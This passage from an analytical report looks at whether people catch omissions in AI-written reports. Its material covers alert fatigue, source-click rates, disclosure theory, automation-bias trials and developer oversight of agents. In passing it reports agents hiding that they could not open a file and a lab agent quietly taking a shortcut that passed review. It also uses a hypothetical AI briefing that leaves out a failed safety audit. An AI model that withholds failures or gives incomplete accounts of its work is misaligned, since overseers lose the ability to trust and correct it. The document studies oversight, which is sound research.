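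This looks much more like habit than case-by-case judgement. We can't tell from it how many of the overrides were wrong, since a doctor may have known from elsewhere that the patient tolerated the drug, or may have had no good alternative. Even if overriding alerts by habit is right for most patients, it can still be wrong for a patient whose alert identified a real danger.

Ray and colleagues found that only one of 22 systematic reviews gave a measurable definition of alert fatigue. They recommend looking for a significant and sustained fall from an established baseline in how often people respond appropriately. Anthropic's figures come closer to this than most override rates do, because refusing was clearly the right response and people did it less often as the session went on. However, a fall within one session does not show that the change is sustained.

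Rarer or firmer alerts can work much better, as *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* found for mandatory alerts at one hospital. But the easiest warnings to attach to AI reports would be frequent and easy to ignore. A line saying that a briefing may be incomplete would be true of every one-page briefing. The executive would see it on all 200 briefings that day, including the supplier briefing with the missing audit, so it would not help them decide which one to check.

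### How often people open the sources

Source links don't interrupt readers or need to be dismissed. Readers have to choose to open them, and in the available data they seldom do.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses browsing records from 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. In March 2025 they made 68,879 Google searches, and 12,593 of these produced an AI summary above the ordinary results. People clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to those pages, although 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources.

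They also clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when a summary appeared, compared with 15% when it didn't. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one. The summaries may have caused some of these differences, but the searches also differed in length. Google showed summaries for 53% of searches with ten or more words and only 8% of those with one or two. The 1% figure doesn't depend on this comparison.

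A Google spokesperson said in MediaPost's *Google hits back at Pew report* that the study used a flawed methodology and a set of searches that didn't represent Google's traffic, and that Google still sends billions of clicks to websites every day. Search Engine Journal also questioned the sample size and how the summaries were collected. Pew reran each search between 7 and 17 April to see whether it produced a summary, so some participants may have seen a different summary, or none, when they searched in March. Pew also matched clicks only to the first three links in each summary, so it may have missed a few clicks on other links.

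These are fair reasons not to treat 1% as exact. But there can be billions of clicks a day across all of Google even if very few are on the sources of AI summaries. Even if the true rate were several times higher, most readers would still be taking the summary on trust. Google later said, as Engadget reported, that people still click when they want to explore a subject further or buy something. That is probably true, but someone who clicks through to buy a product isn't checking the summary.

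Click rates were similarly low before AI summaries. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2020) recorded for a month how readers of English Wikipedia used its references. Readers clicked a reference in 0.29% of page views overall, with rates of 0.56% on desktop computers and 0.13% on mobile phones.

Many people who skip the sources are behaving sensibly. The median AI summary in Pew's study was 67 words long, and many searches are about trivial things. An executive about to sign a three-year contract has far more reason to open a link. People may also use links differently in a chatbot or workplace assistant, where they often have a specific task. Neither study measured reading for an important decision, so we can't conclude from them that executives click this rarely.

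In the Wikipedia study, readers opened references more often on shorter and lower-quality pages. Piccardi and colleagues take this as a sign that people turn to the references when the article doesn't contain what they are looking for. If so, even a careful reader might not click when the article answers their question, and many of the people who did click were looking for more information rather than checking what the article said. The rate of actual checking would then be even lower than the click rate.

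It also means that people go to the sources when they can see that something is missing. A poor article on a town may obviously lack a history section, so the reader looks for the history in the sources. The supplier briefing has figures on deliveries, prices and quality audits and appears complete, so the executive sees no gap that would prompt a look at the sources.

### What developers check when they cannot check everything

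The people in these studies were mostly busy hospital doctors or members of the public with minor questions. One might expect experienced software developers who use AI agents every day to do better, since they know that agents make mistakes and they are often responsible for the result.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* draws on interviews with 17 developers who work with AI agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience. The developers rarely watched an agent while it was working. Most never set out to read the reasoning it displayed, and those who did look at it mostly skimmed. The developers put more effort into writing instructions and going over plans with the agent at the start of a task, and into reviewing the finished work.

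For that final review, many relied on things that were quicker to check than the work itself. Each of these can save a lot of time and each can miss an omission:

- Some looked at the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. A sound plan to review all of a supplier's records wouldn't reveal that the agent later ignored one.
- Some relied on passing tests. A test can show only the faults that it covers, and a supplier briefing has no equivalent.
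- Some skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd. A missing fact leaves nothing odd on the page.
- Some trusted the agent when the subject was new to them, which is when they were least able to notice that something was missing.

One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought it looked fine, but said they were no judge of Go. They had spent the time but lacked the knowledge to use it well, which counts against the idea that attention is always the limit.

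In other cases developers seem to have focused their attention where it mattered most. One approved every line of code in a larger system because colleagues would rely on that person to know how it worked. Another let the agent run freely on prototypes meant only for demonstrations. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found the same pattern in interviews and a survey of software practitioners. How closely they monitored an agent depended on the task's perceived risk, their trust in the agent, time and fatigue.

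This is a reasonable way to divide scarce time if people can tell which tasks are risky. Selective reporting may make that harder, because people judge the risk partly from the report itself. The supplier briefing makes the renewal look routine, so an executive who checks only risky contracts closely would skip this one. The executive would have looked harder if the briefing had mentioned the audit.

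The interviews took place in July and August 2025. The developers worked for well-resourced technology companies, used agents heavily, and mostly gave them small tasks, which are easier to review. The researchers expect less experienced people to find oversight harder. A sample of 17 can't show how common these habits are, but it shows that even experienced users who value careful review have settled for quicker substitutes.

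### Can a few careful readers protect everyone else?

One reply is that not everyone has to check. If a few people read carefully and report the problems they find, the rest can benefit without opening any links.

This works well for Wikipedia. Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2021) counted 43 million clicks from English Wikipedia to outside websites in one month, roughly a third of them on cited references. That is about 14 million openings of a source, even though any one reader hardly ever opens one. If r is the chance that one reader opens a reference and n people read the same page, the chance that at least one of them does is

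1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

assuming that they act independently. At Wikipedia's average rate of 0.29%:

| Readers of the same text | Chance that at least one opens a reference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 12 | 3.4% |
| 100 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 95% |

A reader who opens a reference may not find a mistake, so for any number of readers, the chance of a correction is lower than the chance that someone opens a reference. But a popular article has far more than 1,000 readers. Some of them will already know the subject and may notice a missing fact without opening a reference. Any of them can then edit the page, which corrects it for later readers.

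Careful readers can also protect others by taking their business elsewhere. Online licence terms are a good example because every customer gets the same text. Suppose an unfair clause earns a company an extra m from each customer who doesn't notice it, and costs the company a profit of π for each customer who notices and leaves. If a share s of customers read carefully, the clause pays whenever

(1 − s) × m > s × π

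If 10% of customers read the terms and leave because of a clause, the company loses by including it only if each of them was worth more than nine times what it gains from each customer who stays. If 1% do, the threshold is 99 times. So a small minority protects the rest only when losing a customer costs the company far more than it gains from the clause per remaining customer, or when the careful readers complain enough to drive others away too.

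Both kinds of protection are much weaker when each report is private. Suppose 1,000 executives each receive a briefing about a different supplier, and each briefing leaves out something important. If they open sources at the same rate as Wikipedia readers, about three will open one. Even if all three find what was left out, the other 997 briefings stay uncorrected, because each was read only by an executive who didn't check. If all 1,000 had read the same text, one discovery could have corrected it for everyone.

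Some protection remains, because the 1,000 briefings may come from the same AI system. If that system tends to leave out failed audits, an executive who catches it once can complain to the developer, and a fix would help every user. But the executive has to realise that the omission is part of a pattern, and one briefing gives little reason to think so. The records that would prove the pattern are usually confidential, so users at different companies can't easily compare cases.

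Personalisation could weaken the argument further. A company with one set of licence terms must offer the same terms to customers who read them and customers who don't. An AI system that adapts to each user could give fuller reports to people who ask questions and open sources, because those people reject thin ones. These users would then have little to complain about, and their checking would no longer protect other users.

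An organisation can regain some of the advantage of a shared text by keeping one briefing on each supplier for everyone who deals with that supplier. Someone in operations who knew about the failed audit could then notice that it was missing and add it before the executive decides on the contract. The briefing would be longer and less tailored, because it would have to serve both the executive and the colleague who only wants delivery dates.

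## Do readers notice what a report leaves out?

Even an executive who never opens a source link could be protected by being suspicious of omissions. If a briefing covers a supplier's deliveries, prices and quality but not its safety, the executive could assume that the safety record is bad and refuse to sign until someone produces it. This would take the executive almost no time. Economists have shown that, under certain conditions, omissions can't mislead readers who reason this way.

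Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller can't lie but can be vague, for example by promising "at least three". If the seller gives no number, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by mentioning them. If the seller promises at least six, buyers should likewise conclude that there are exactly six, so the seller gains nothing by being vague.

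The same reasoning applies to a safety score. Suppose a supplier's score is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100. The supplier can show buyers a certificate with the true score or say nothing, and buyers pay more when they expect a higher score.

| Suppliers still silent | Score buyers expect from a silent supplier | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 80 and 100 |
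| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | Nobody |

Economists call this unravelling, and it doesn't depend on these particular numbers. In any group of silent suppliers with different scores, the best one is above the group's average, so it gains by disclosing. Only the worst supplier has no reason to disclose, and buyers can tell from its silence that it is the worst.

Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very bad news, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

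### When silence gives the facts away

Milgrom's result holds if communication costs nothing and the decision-maker can detect any withholding. Someone buying apples knows exactly what the seller hasn't told them, but the executive would notice that safety audits were missing only if they thought of them unprompted. Nor could the executive treat every omission as bad news, because a one-page briefing always leaves something out and they would never renew a contract.

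Readers also need to know that the sender has the information. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits Dye's 1985 work with showing that unravelling is incomplete when readers can't tell silence from ignorance. In the example, suppose that half of all suppliers have never had an inspection, and buyers can't tell which. An uninspected supplier's expected score is 60. If the inspected suppliers with scores of 20 and 40 also stay silent, buyers should expect a silent supplier to score

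(50 × 60 + 10 × 20 + 10 × 40) ÷ 70 ≈ 51

where the weights are percentages of all suppliers. The supplier with a score of 40 now does better by hiding it, and the supplier with a score of 20 passes for a 51. A supplier with 60 still discloses.

AI systems give readers reason for this kind of doubt. When Guo and colleagues tested agents, many hid that they couldn't open a file. If a briefing doesn't mention safety audits, there may not have been any, the system may not have read the file, or it may have read the file and left the result out. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a similar problem with hedge funds. Investors don't know how long a fund has been trading, so a fund with poor early returns can show only its later ones and pass for a younger fund.

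*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that a cost of disclosure can also stop unravelling, but only if it is large enough. If the certificate costs a supplier the equivalent of 5 points, the supplier with a score of 40 still discloses, because 35 is better than the 30 that buyers would expect if it and the worst supplier both stayed silent. If the certificate costs 25 points, disclosing leaves that supplier with only 15, less than the 20 it would get from even the most suspicious buyer by staying silent. The sender bears the cost in these models, but much of the burden of a fuller briefing falls on the executive, who asked for one page because reading takes time.

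A sender can also stay silent safely when the reader faces a yes-or-no decision. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) cites earlier work in which this kind of discreteness lets a sender withhold information. In the example, suppose the executive will renew with any supplier whose expected score is at least 50. If every supplier stays silent, the executive expects a score of 60 from each and renews with all of them. The supplier with a score of 100 would gain nothing by proving it, and if it stays silent too, the executive can't tell it apart from the supplier with 20.

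Finally, the theory assumes that the reader knows what the sender wants. Buyers know that a seller wants a higher price, so they know which facts a seller would hide. An AI system may have no stake in the renewal and may leave facts out by accident. If it dropped facts at random, it would be as likely to omit a passed safety audit as a failed one, and the executive would be wrong to infer from the omission that the audit had failed.

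### What people infer from silence

Even when these conditions hold, readers still have to draw the right conclusion. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple laboratory game. One player learned a secret number and chose whether to show it to another player, who then guessed it. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the guesser earned more when it was closer to the secret number. If the first player hid the number, the guesser therefore knew what was missing and why.

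The players who knew the secret number disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was unfavourable, which is the first step the theory predicts. But many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence, so unravelling was incomplete. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they believed. The guessers' choices largely matched their beliefs, which suggests that they misjudged what silence meant rather than guessed carelessly. The players who knew the number predicted the guesses accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions.

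Trusting readers can also give the sender less reason to disclose. In the supplier example, suppose that some buyers treat a silent supplier as average, with a score of 60, while the rest assume the worst. If more than half of buyers are trusting, a silent supplier gets an average rating above 40, so the supplier with a score of 40 stays silent along with the worst one. Even the suspicious buyers then learn less, because silence no longer identifies the worst supplier.

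Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion when people did not get repeated feedback. Someone who learned the true number after every guess would soon see that silence usually meant a low number. Executives seldom get such feedback. If the supplier's factory has an accident two years later, the executive may never connect it with a line missing from an old briefing.

### When readers know they have heard only one side

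An executive might do better if told outright that the report was incomplete. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) tested nearly the same situation in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*. Students read short legal cases and predicted how many of 20 jurors would side with the plaintiff. In one case, a drugstore manager had a union representative arrested for refusing to stop talking to staff on the shop floor, and the representative sued for false arrest. Some students read a summary of the facts and one side's arguments, while others read both sides.

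The researchers made it as easy as possible for students to allow for the missing side. They repeatedly told those who saw only one side that the jurors had read both. The arguments were predictable and added no facts to the summary. The researchers assigned the sides at random, so there was no reason to think the side a student saw was the stronger one.

| Average predicted votes for the plaintiff, out of 20 | Saw only the plaintiff's side | Saw both sides | Saw only the defendant's side |
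|---|---|---|---|
| Written arguments, 137 students | 12.3 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Longer arguments on video, 203 students | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.7 |

The students still leaned towards the side they had seen. The effect was largest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments, which is also when hearing the other side would matter most.

Seeing one side also made the students slightly more confident. Brenner and colleagues asked each student for a range that they were 90% sure would contain the true number of votes. With written arguments, the range averaged 10.4 votes for students who had seen one side and 11.1 for those who had seen both. With video, the averages were 7.9 and 8.6. Yet 60% of another group, when asked directly, said they would be more confident after seeing both sides, which is the right principle but one they probably wouldn't have applied.

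The likely explanation is that people feel sure when the information they have fits together. In the supplier briefing, prompt deliveries, falling prices and passed quality audits all favor the supplier. Adding the failed safety audit would make the briefing more accurate and leave the executive less sure.

In a final experiment with 149 students, a single question reduced the bias. Before predicting the votes, half the students rated whether the other side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap between the predictions of students who saw opposite sides averaged 7.1 votes without this question and 2.7 with it. The students rated the unseen arguments as only slightly weaker on average, so the bias seems to have come more from neglecting the other side than from underrating its arguments.

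Ticking one of five boxes takes seconds, so a lack of time can't have been the main problem here, which is evidence against the claim that attention, measured in minutes, is the limit. But the question worked because the students could imagine the missing arguments from what they already had. The executive can't discover a failed safety audit by thinking about delivery times. At best, a similar question might remind the executive to ask whether there had been one.

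People sometimes do take missing information into account. Brenner and colleagues cite studies in which people judged products or job candidates with some details left out and seemed to assume a below-average value for each missing detail. This is a mild version of the suspicion in the unravelling argument, and it may depend on how visible the gap is. For example, a flat advertised without a rent looks odd beside ten that list one. Brenner and colleagues also cite work showing that people often neglect facts that nobody has spelled out, even when they could easily recall them or work them out. The supplier briefing seems closer to this second case, because nothing on the page prompts readers to make the comparison.

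### Wrong advice and a machine's silence

None of these experiments involved AI, but research on automation bias does. It distinguishes two kinds of error that people make when they rely too much on a machine. A nurse who gives the wrong dose because the software recommended it makes an error of commission. A nurse who misses a dangerous drug interaction because the software showed no alert makes an error of omission. So does an executive who renews a contract because she saw no problems in the briefing. Most of the recent experiments with language models, however, have tested errors of commission.

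In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, or about 12 minutes each. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual references. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

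Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the scores cover all six cases and the errors affected only the three that contained them, the drop in those three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably even larger.

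Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial shows the effect of wrong information in general. This is a fair objection, since no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. The trial therefore can't show that physicians trusted the advice because a machine gave it. It also had no group without advice, so some of the gap may come from good advice helping the other physicians. Everyone had taken the 20-hour AI course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped, only that it wasn't enough to prevent the damage.

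It makes little difference to the executive whether a bad briefing would have been just as misleading if a person had written it, but this matters more when choosing a remedy. If people are equally vulnerable to plausible errors from any source, teaching them to be wary of AI in particular may not help much.

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) came closer to isolating the effect of the machine's suggestion. They showed 27 radiologists mammograms along with suggestions that the researchers had prepared but attributed to an AI system. Wrong suggestions sharply reduced accuracy at every level of experience, though the most experienced radiologists resisted them better. The radiologists also had the mammogram in front of them throughout, whereas the executive has only the briefing.

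*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that readers' accuracy also fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer. This is closer to selective reporting, because the AI misleads the reader by failing to point something out. But Sánchez warns that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

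A much larger trial is more reassuring. Sánchez describes how Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists, then counted the cancers found between screening rounds, some of which the screening had presumably missed. If radiologists had stopped looking carefully where the AI flagged nothing, and the AI had missed many cancers, this number should have been higher in the AI group. It was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Screening with AI also caught a larger share of the cancers (80.5% against 73.8%), with 44% less reading work.

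So it can be reasonable to rely on a machine when it flags nothing, provided it seldom misses anything. The totals could still hide some missed cancers that an unaided radiologist would have found, if these were offset by others that only the AI found. But the researchers could count the misses, because a missed cancer usually becomes apparent later. Few firms record the facts that their briefings should have included, so most executives have no similar evidence that they can rely on a briefing that raises no concerns.

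People can also rely on AI too little. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on open-ended diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A physician who ignored its advice would have missed useful information, so teaching people to distrust everything an AI system tells them would also do harm.

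### Does showing the reasoning help?

If a report showed how the system reached its conclusion, readers might spot a gap in the reasoning. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans. Some worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in a diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

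| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (may be chance) | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points (may be chance) | 80.0% (first on the list) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

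Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results overall. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the full reasoning as with hardly any. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, so some of the benefit may have come from better advice.

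To separate the effect of the format from that of the advice's correctness, Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats. In these cases, radiologists were correct 89.6% of the time with little explanation, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with the reasoning, and the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. They note that this comparison leaves out cases where the advice made more difference. In another analysis, which used all the cases and adjusted for whether the advice was correct, radiologists still did better with the reasoning. It remains unclear how much the format itself helps.

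The 80% for the list is surprising, because a list of alternatives should encourage people to consider the other entries. But GPT-4 put the wrong diagnosis first in seven cases with the list and gave a wrong diagnosis in only four or five with the other formats. Radiologists might have made the same mistake without help in some of those seven cases.

The cases most relevant to selective reporting are the four in which the list left out the correct diagnosis. A list of five looks thorough, and a busy reader may not think to look for a sixth. The 80% figure measures how often radiologists followed the first entry, not how often they identified a diagnosis missing from the list.

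### From wrong diagnoses to missing facts

The experiments differ in what was wrong with the information and in what readers could compare it with.

| Experiment | Error or omission | What readers had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Omission | The knowledge that one number was missing |
| Brenner and colleagues | Omission | A summary of the case and a reminder that one side was missing |
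| Qazi and colleagues | Error | The written case and their usual references |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Error | The mammogram |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Mostly error | The scan and a short description |

None of these studies tested the situation in the supplier case, where an AI system's briefing looks complete but leaves out a fact the reader couldn't guess. In both omission experiments, people knew what kind of thing was missing and still didn't allow for it enough. An executive who doesn't know that anything is missing has even less reason to adjust, and so probably wouldn't do better without help.

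The error experiments are harder to apply to omissions. Readers would probably catch omissions less often than errors, since an omission gives them nothing to object to. But omissions could also do less damage on average. A wrong diagnosis pushes the physician towards a particular mistake, while an omission doesn't change what the reader already knows. An executive who already worried about factory safety would probably still ask about it after reading a briefing that didn't mention it. The 14-point drop in the physicians' scores therefore can't be used to estimate how often readers miss omissions or how much damage omissions do.

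A direct comparison would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give managers the same supplier files and one of three briefings: one that reports the failed safety audit, one that leaves it out, and one that falsely claims the supplier passed. If managers with the second briefing found the failed audit much less often than managers with the third, that would show that omissions are harder to catch than false claims, and by how much.

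## Would more time and effort be enough?

The same experiment could also show which limit matters most. Researchers could give some managers an extra hour with the supplier's files, pay others for finding the fault, lend others a purchasing specialist, and give the rest access to the complete record. If the extra hour helped far more than anything else, attention would be the main limit.

The closest existing studies change only one or two of these conditions, and most of them use wrong AI answers rather than omissions. To interpret them, it helps to break the task into steps. The executive has to check the briefing, get hold of the record, recognise the missing fact as important and act on it. If these steps are independent,

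chance of catching the omission = chance of checking × chance of getting the record × chance of recognising the fact × chance of acting on it

Here are two executives, with invented numbers:

| | 200 briefings a day, open files | One big contract, mostly closed files |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the briefing | 2.5% | 90% |
| Can get the record | 80% | 20% |
| Recognises the fact | 80% | 80% |
| Acts on it | 80% | 80% |
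| **Catches the omission** | **1.3%** | **11.5%** |
| Catches it if they always check | 51% | 13% |
| Catches it if the record is always open | 1.6% | 58% |

The first executive is limited by attention and the second by access, so more time and effort could be enough for one report but not for another.

### More time

In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave 485 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. On six of them, people could ask an AI assistant, which gave the right answer to some and the tempting wrong answer to others. About half the participants had 30 seconds per puzzle, and the rest had no time limit.

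Extra time didn't make people more likely to reject bad advice. Those who asked the assistant followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time with a 30-second limit and 74.6% of the time without one. Extra time did help them somewhat to solve the puzzles. When the assistant was wrong, people who used it at least twice answered 12.1% of the puzzles correctly with 30 seconds and 20.4% with unlimited time. But on the puzzle without an assistant, 46.9% of those with unlimited time were right.

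Frequent users may have been worse at puzzles to begin with. But in another experiment, Shaw and Nave randomly assigned who had the assistant. People without it got 45.8% right, while people with it got 31.5% right when the assistant was wrong. Everything they needed was on the screen, so they didn't lack information. The researchers could offer people time but couldn't make them spend it thinking.

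Time pressure may make people rely on AI slightly more. In a pathology experiment reported in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Their average reliance on the AI's advice, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. These averages include reliance on both good and bad advice.

*Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* found clear evidence that rushing people made them worse at reasoning problems, but only equivocal evidence that slowing them down helped slightly. If checking a briefing works the same way, an executive would gain more by going from 20 seconds to six minutes than from six minutes to an hour. But checking a briefing may be different, because an executive with 400 pages of records can read more of them in an hour, whereas spending longer on a short puzzle provides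 no new information.

### More reason to be careful

People who have time may still not use it, so researchers have also tried paying them. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, chosen so that the AI's advice was almost always wrong. Participants could always answer "I don't know". In one experiment with 843 people, some gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". They saw a reminder of these terms before every question.

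| | No AI, no money | No AI, money | AI available, no money | AI available, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said "I don't know" | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |

With money at stake, people asked the AI for help less often (4.53 times in six questions, down from 5.27) and got more answers right. But they still answered 92% of the questions and got about five in six of those wrong. That works out to an average loss of about 6 cents a question, when they could have declined every question and lost nothing.

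Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline to answer, but they found no significant sign of this in any of the three experiments that tested it. Money made people slightly more willing to decline in some comparisons, but never enough to offset the effect of having an AI answer. Postponing a contract until you know more is similar to saying "I don't know", and a fluent briefing may make an executive less likely to do so even when a mistake would be expensive.

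The film questions gave people nothing to check, so a motivated participant could only rely on memory or decline. Effort could help with the puzzles, and the results there were better. In a third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among people who got neither money nor feedback. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and executives rarely get such immediate feedback.

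Paying people for accuracy may not help even when they are able to check, though. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked suggested emissions figures against tables from company reports. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. But people accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply the right figure after flagging a wrong one. This is good evidence that even a small amount of extra work discourages checking.

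Other results suggest more strongly that payment helps. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the bonus was larger, and attributes this to people weighing the effort of checking against its benefit. In a pilot for *ChatBench* (2025) that offered a small payment, average accuracy was higher than in an earlier, unpaid pilot in 19 of 27 comparisons. The evidence is also thin. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 97 papers on decisions made with AI and found that only 12 discussed the effect of incentives.

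Holding people accountable can backfire if it targets the wrong thing. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it. Those who learned that a researcher would review how they used the AI followed it less and got fewer answers right, although everyone's pay depended only on performance. They seem to have wanted to avoid looking dependent on the AI. A firm that wants managers to catch omissions would do better to review whether the managers found the important facts than how often they agreed with the AI.

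### When the record is closed or too long

The one-page briefing omits the failed audit, so an executive who has only the briefing can't find it, however carefully they read. But access to the full record may not be enough either. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a July report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a team of five AI agents asked which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to produce two city names. Reading the messages at 240 words a minute would take about 30 minutes, the executive's whole daily allowance.

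The problem is partly limited attention and partly design. Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight requires people to understand the system, see what it did, control it and intervene in time. Developers often supply pause buttons and approval prompts, which help with control and timely intervention, but neglect the understanding and visibility people need to know when to use them.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) came close to comparing the effects of access and motivation. Online workers judged the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini model, including 280 that an AI fact-checker was unsure about.

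| Help or reward | Accuracy on the 280 sentences |
|---|---|
| None | 67.3% |
| Bonus for accuracy | 68.9% (difference may be chance) |
| Search results found by the AI | 68.7% (difference may be chance) |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations and bonus | 72.4% |

Workers who reached at least 80% accuracy earned a large bonus, equal to their hourly pay, but the bonus helped less than the quotations did. It may have helped on harder cases. On sentences that the fact-checker had misjudged, unaided workers were right 67.1% of the time with the bonus and 61.4% without it.

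This is weaker evidence for access over effort than it first appears, because the workers could already search the web and the quotations saved them work. The advantage of the quotations was also smaller among workers with the bonus (72.4% against 68.9%), and that difference could be due to chance. The result fits the attention claim if the workers didn't want to search for longer, but counts against it if the AI found evidence that they would have missed even with a longer search.

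### When the reader doesn't know enough

Passi and Singh also followed a biology laboratory that was testing AI agents on routine analysis. One agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used one fly to represent the group instead of averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the flies. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and the researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

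A visitor could have spent a day on the same log without seeing a problem, because they wouldn't have known how the laboratory calculates an average. The developer who reviewed every line of unfamiliar Go code also lacked the knowledge needed to spot a problem. *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* also found that knowing the rule needed to solve a problem helped explain how well people did, separately from how fast they worked or whether they were paid.

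Expertise can also fade. In *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish doctors who lose diagnostic skills through reliance on AI from trainees who never acquire them. If the same happens in purchasing, a manager who has read only briefings for five years may no longer know which records a supplier's file should contain, and an extra hour wouldn't restore that knowledge.

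The evidence for this is weaker than the argument. Liu and colleagues report that heavy AI use goes with weaker critical thinking, but people who think less critically may also use AI more. Their review doesn't measure how quickly skills fade. Jain and colleagues offer indirect support. Their workers became more accurate with practice, until the search results and quotations no longer helped. People who stop practising may well lose some of that ability, though the study didn't test this.

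Skill loss is also partly a result of scarce attention. Most people stop reading the originals because they are busy. This can lead to a shortage of expertise later, and by then more time will no longer fix the problem.

### When the reader can't act, or doesn't want to

Governments often rely on an official to catch a machine's mistakes. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on this. He found three approaches and argues that all of them fail:

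- Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. An agency can satisfy them with an official who signs whatever the machine recommends.
- Some give officials discretion to overrule the machine. Green cites studies in which people overruled it in the wrong cases. American judges, for example, often rejected recommendations to release defendants, and were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.
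- Some demand "meaningful" oversight, in which officials understand the system and weigh all the relevant information. Green found that explanations often don't help people spot errors, and that people lean on automated advice even after training and instructions to verify it.

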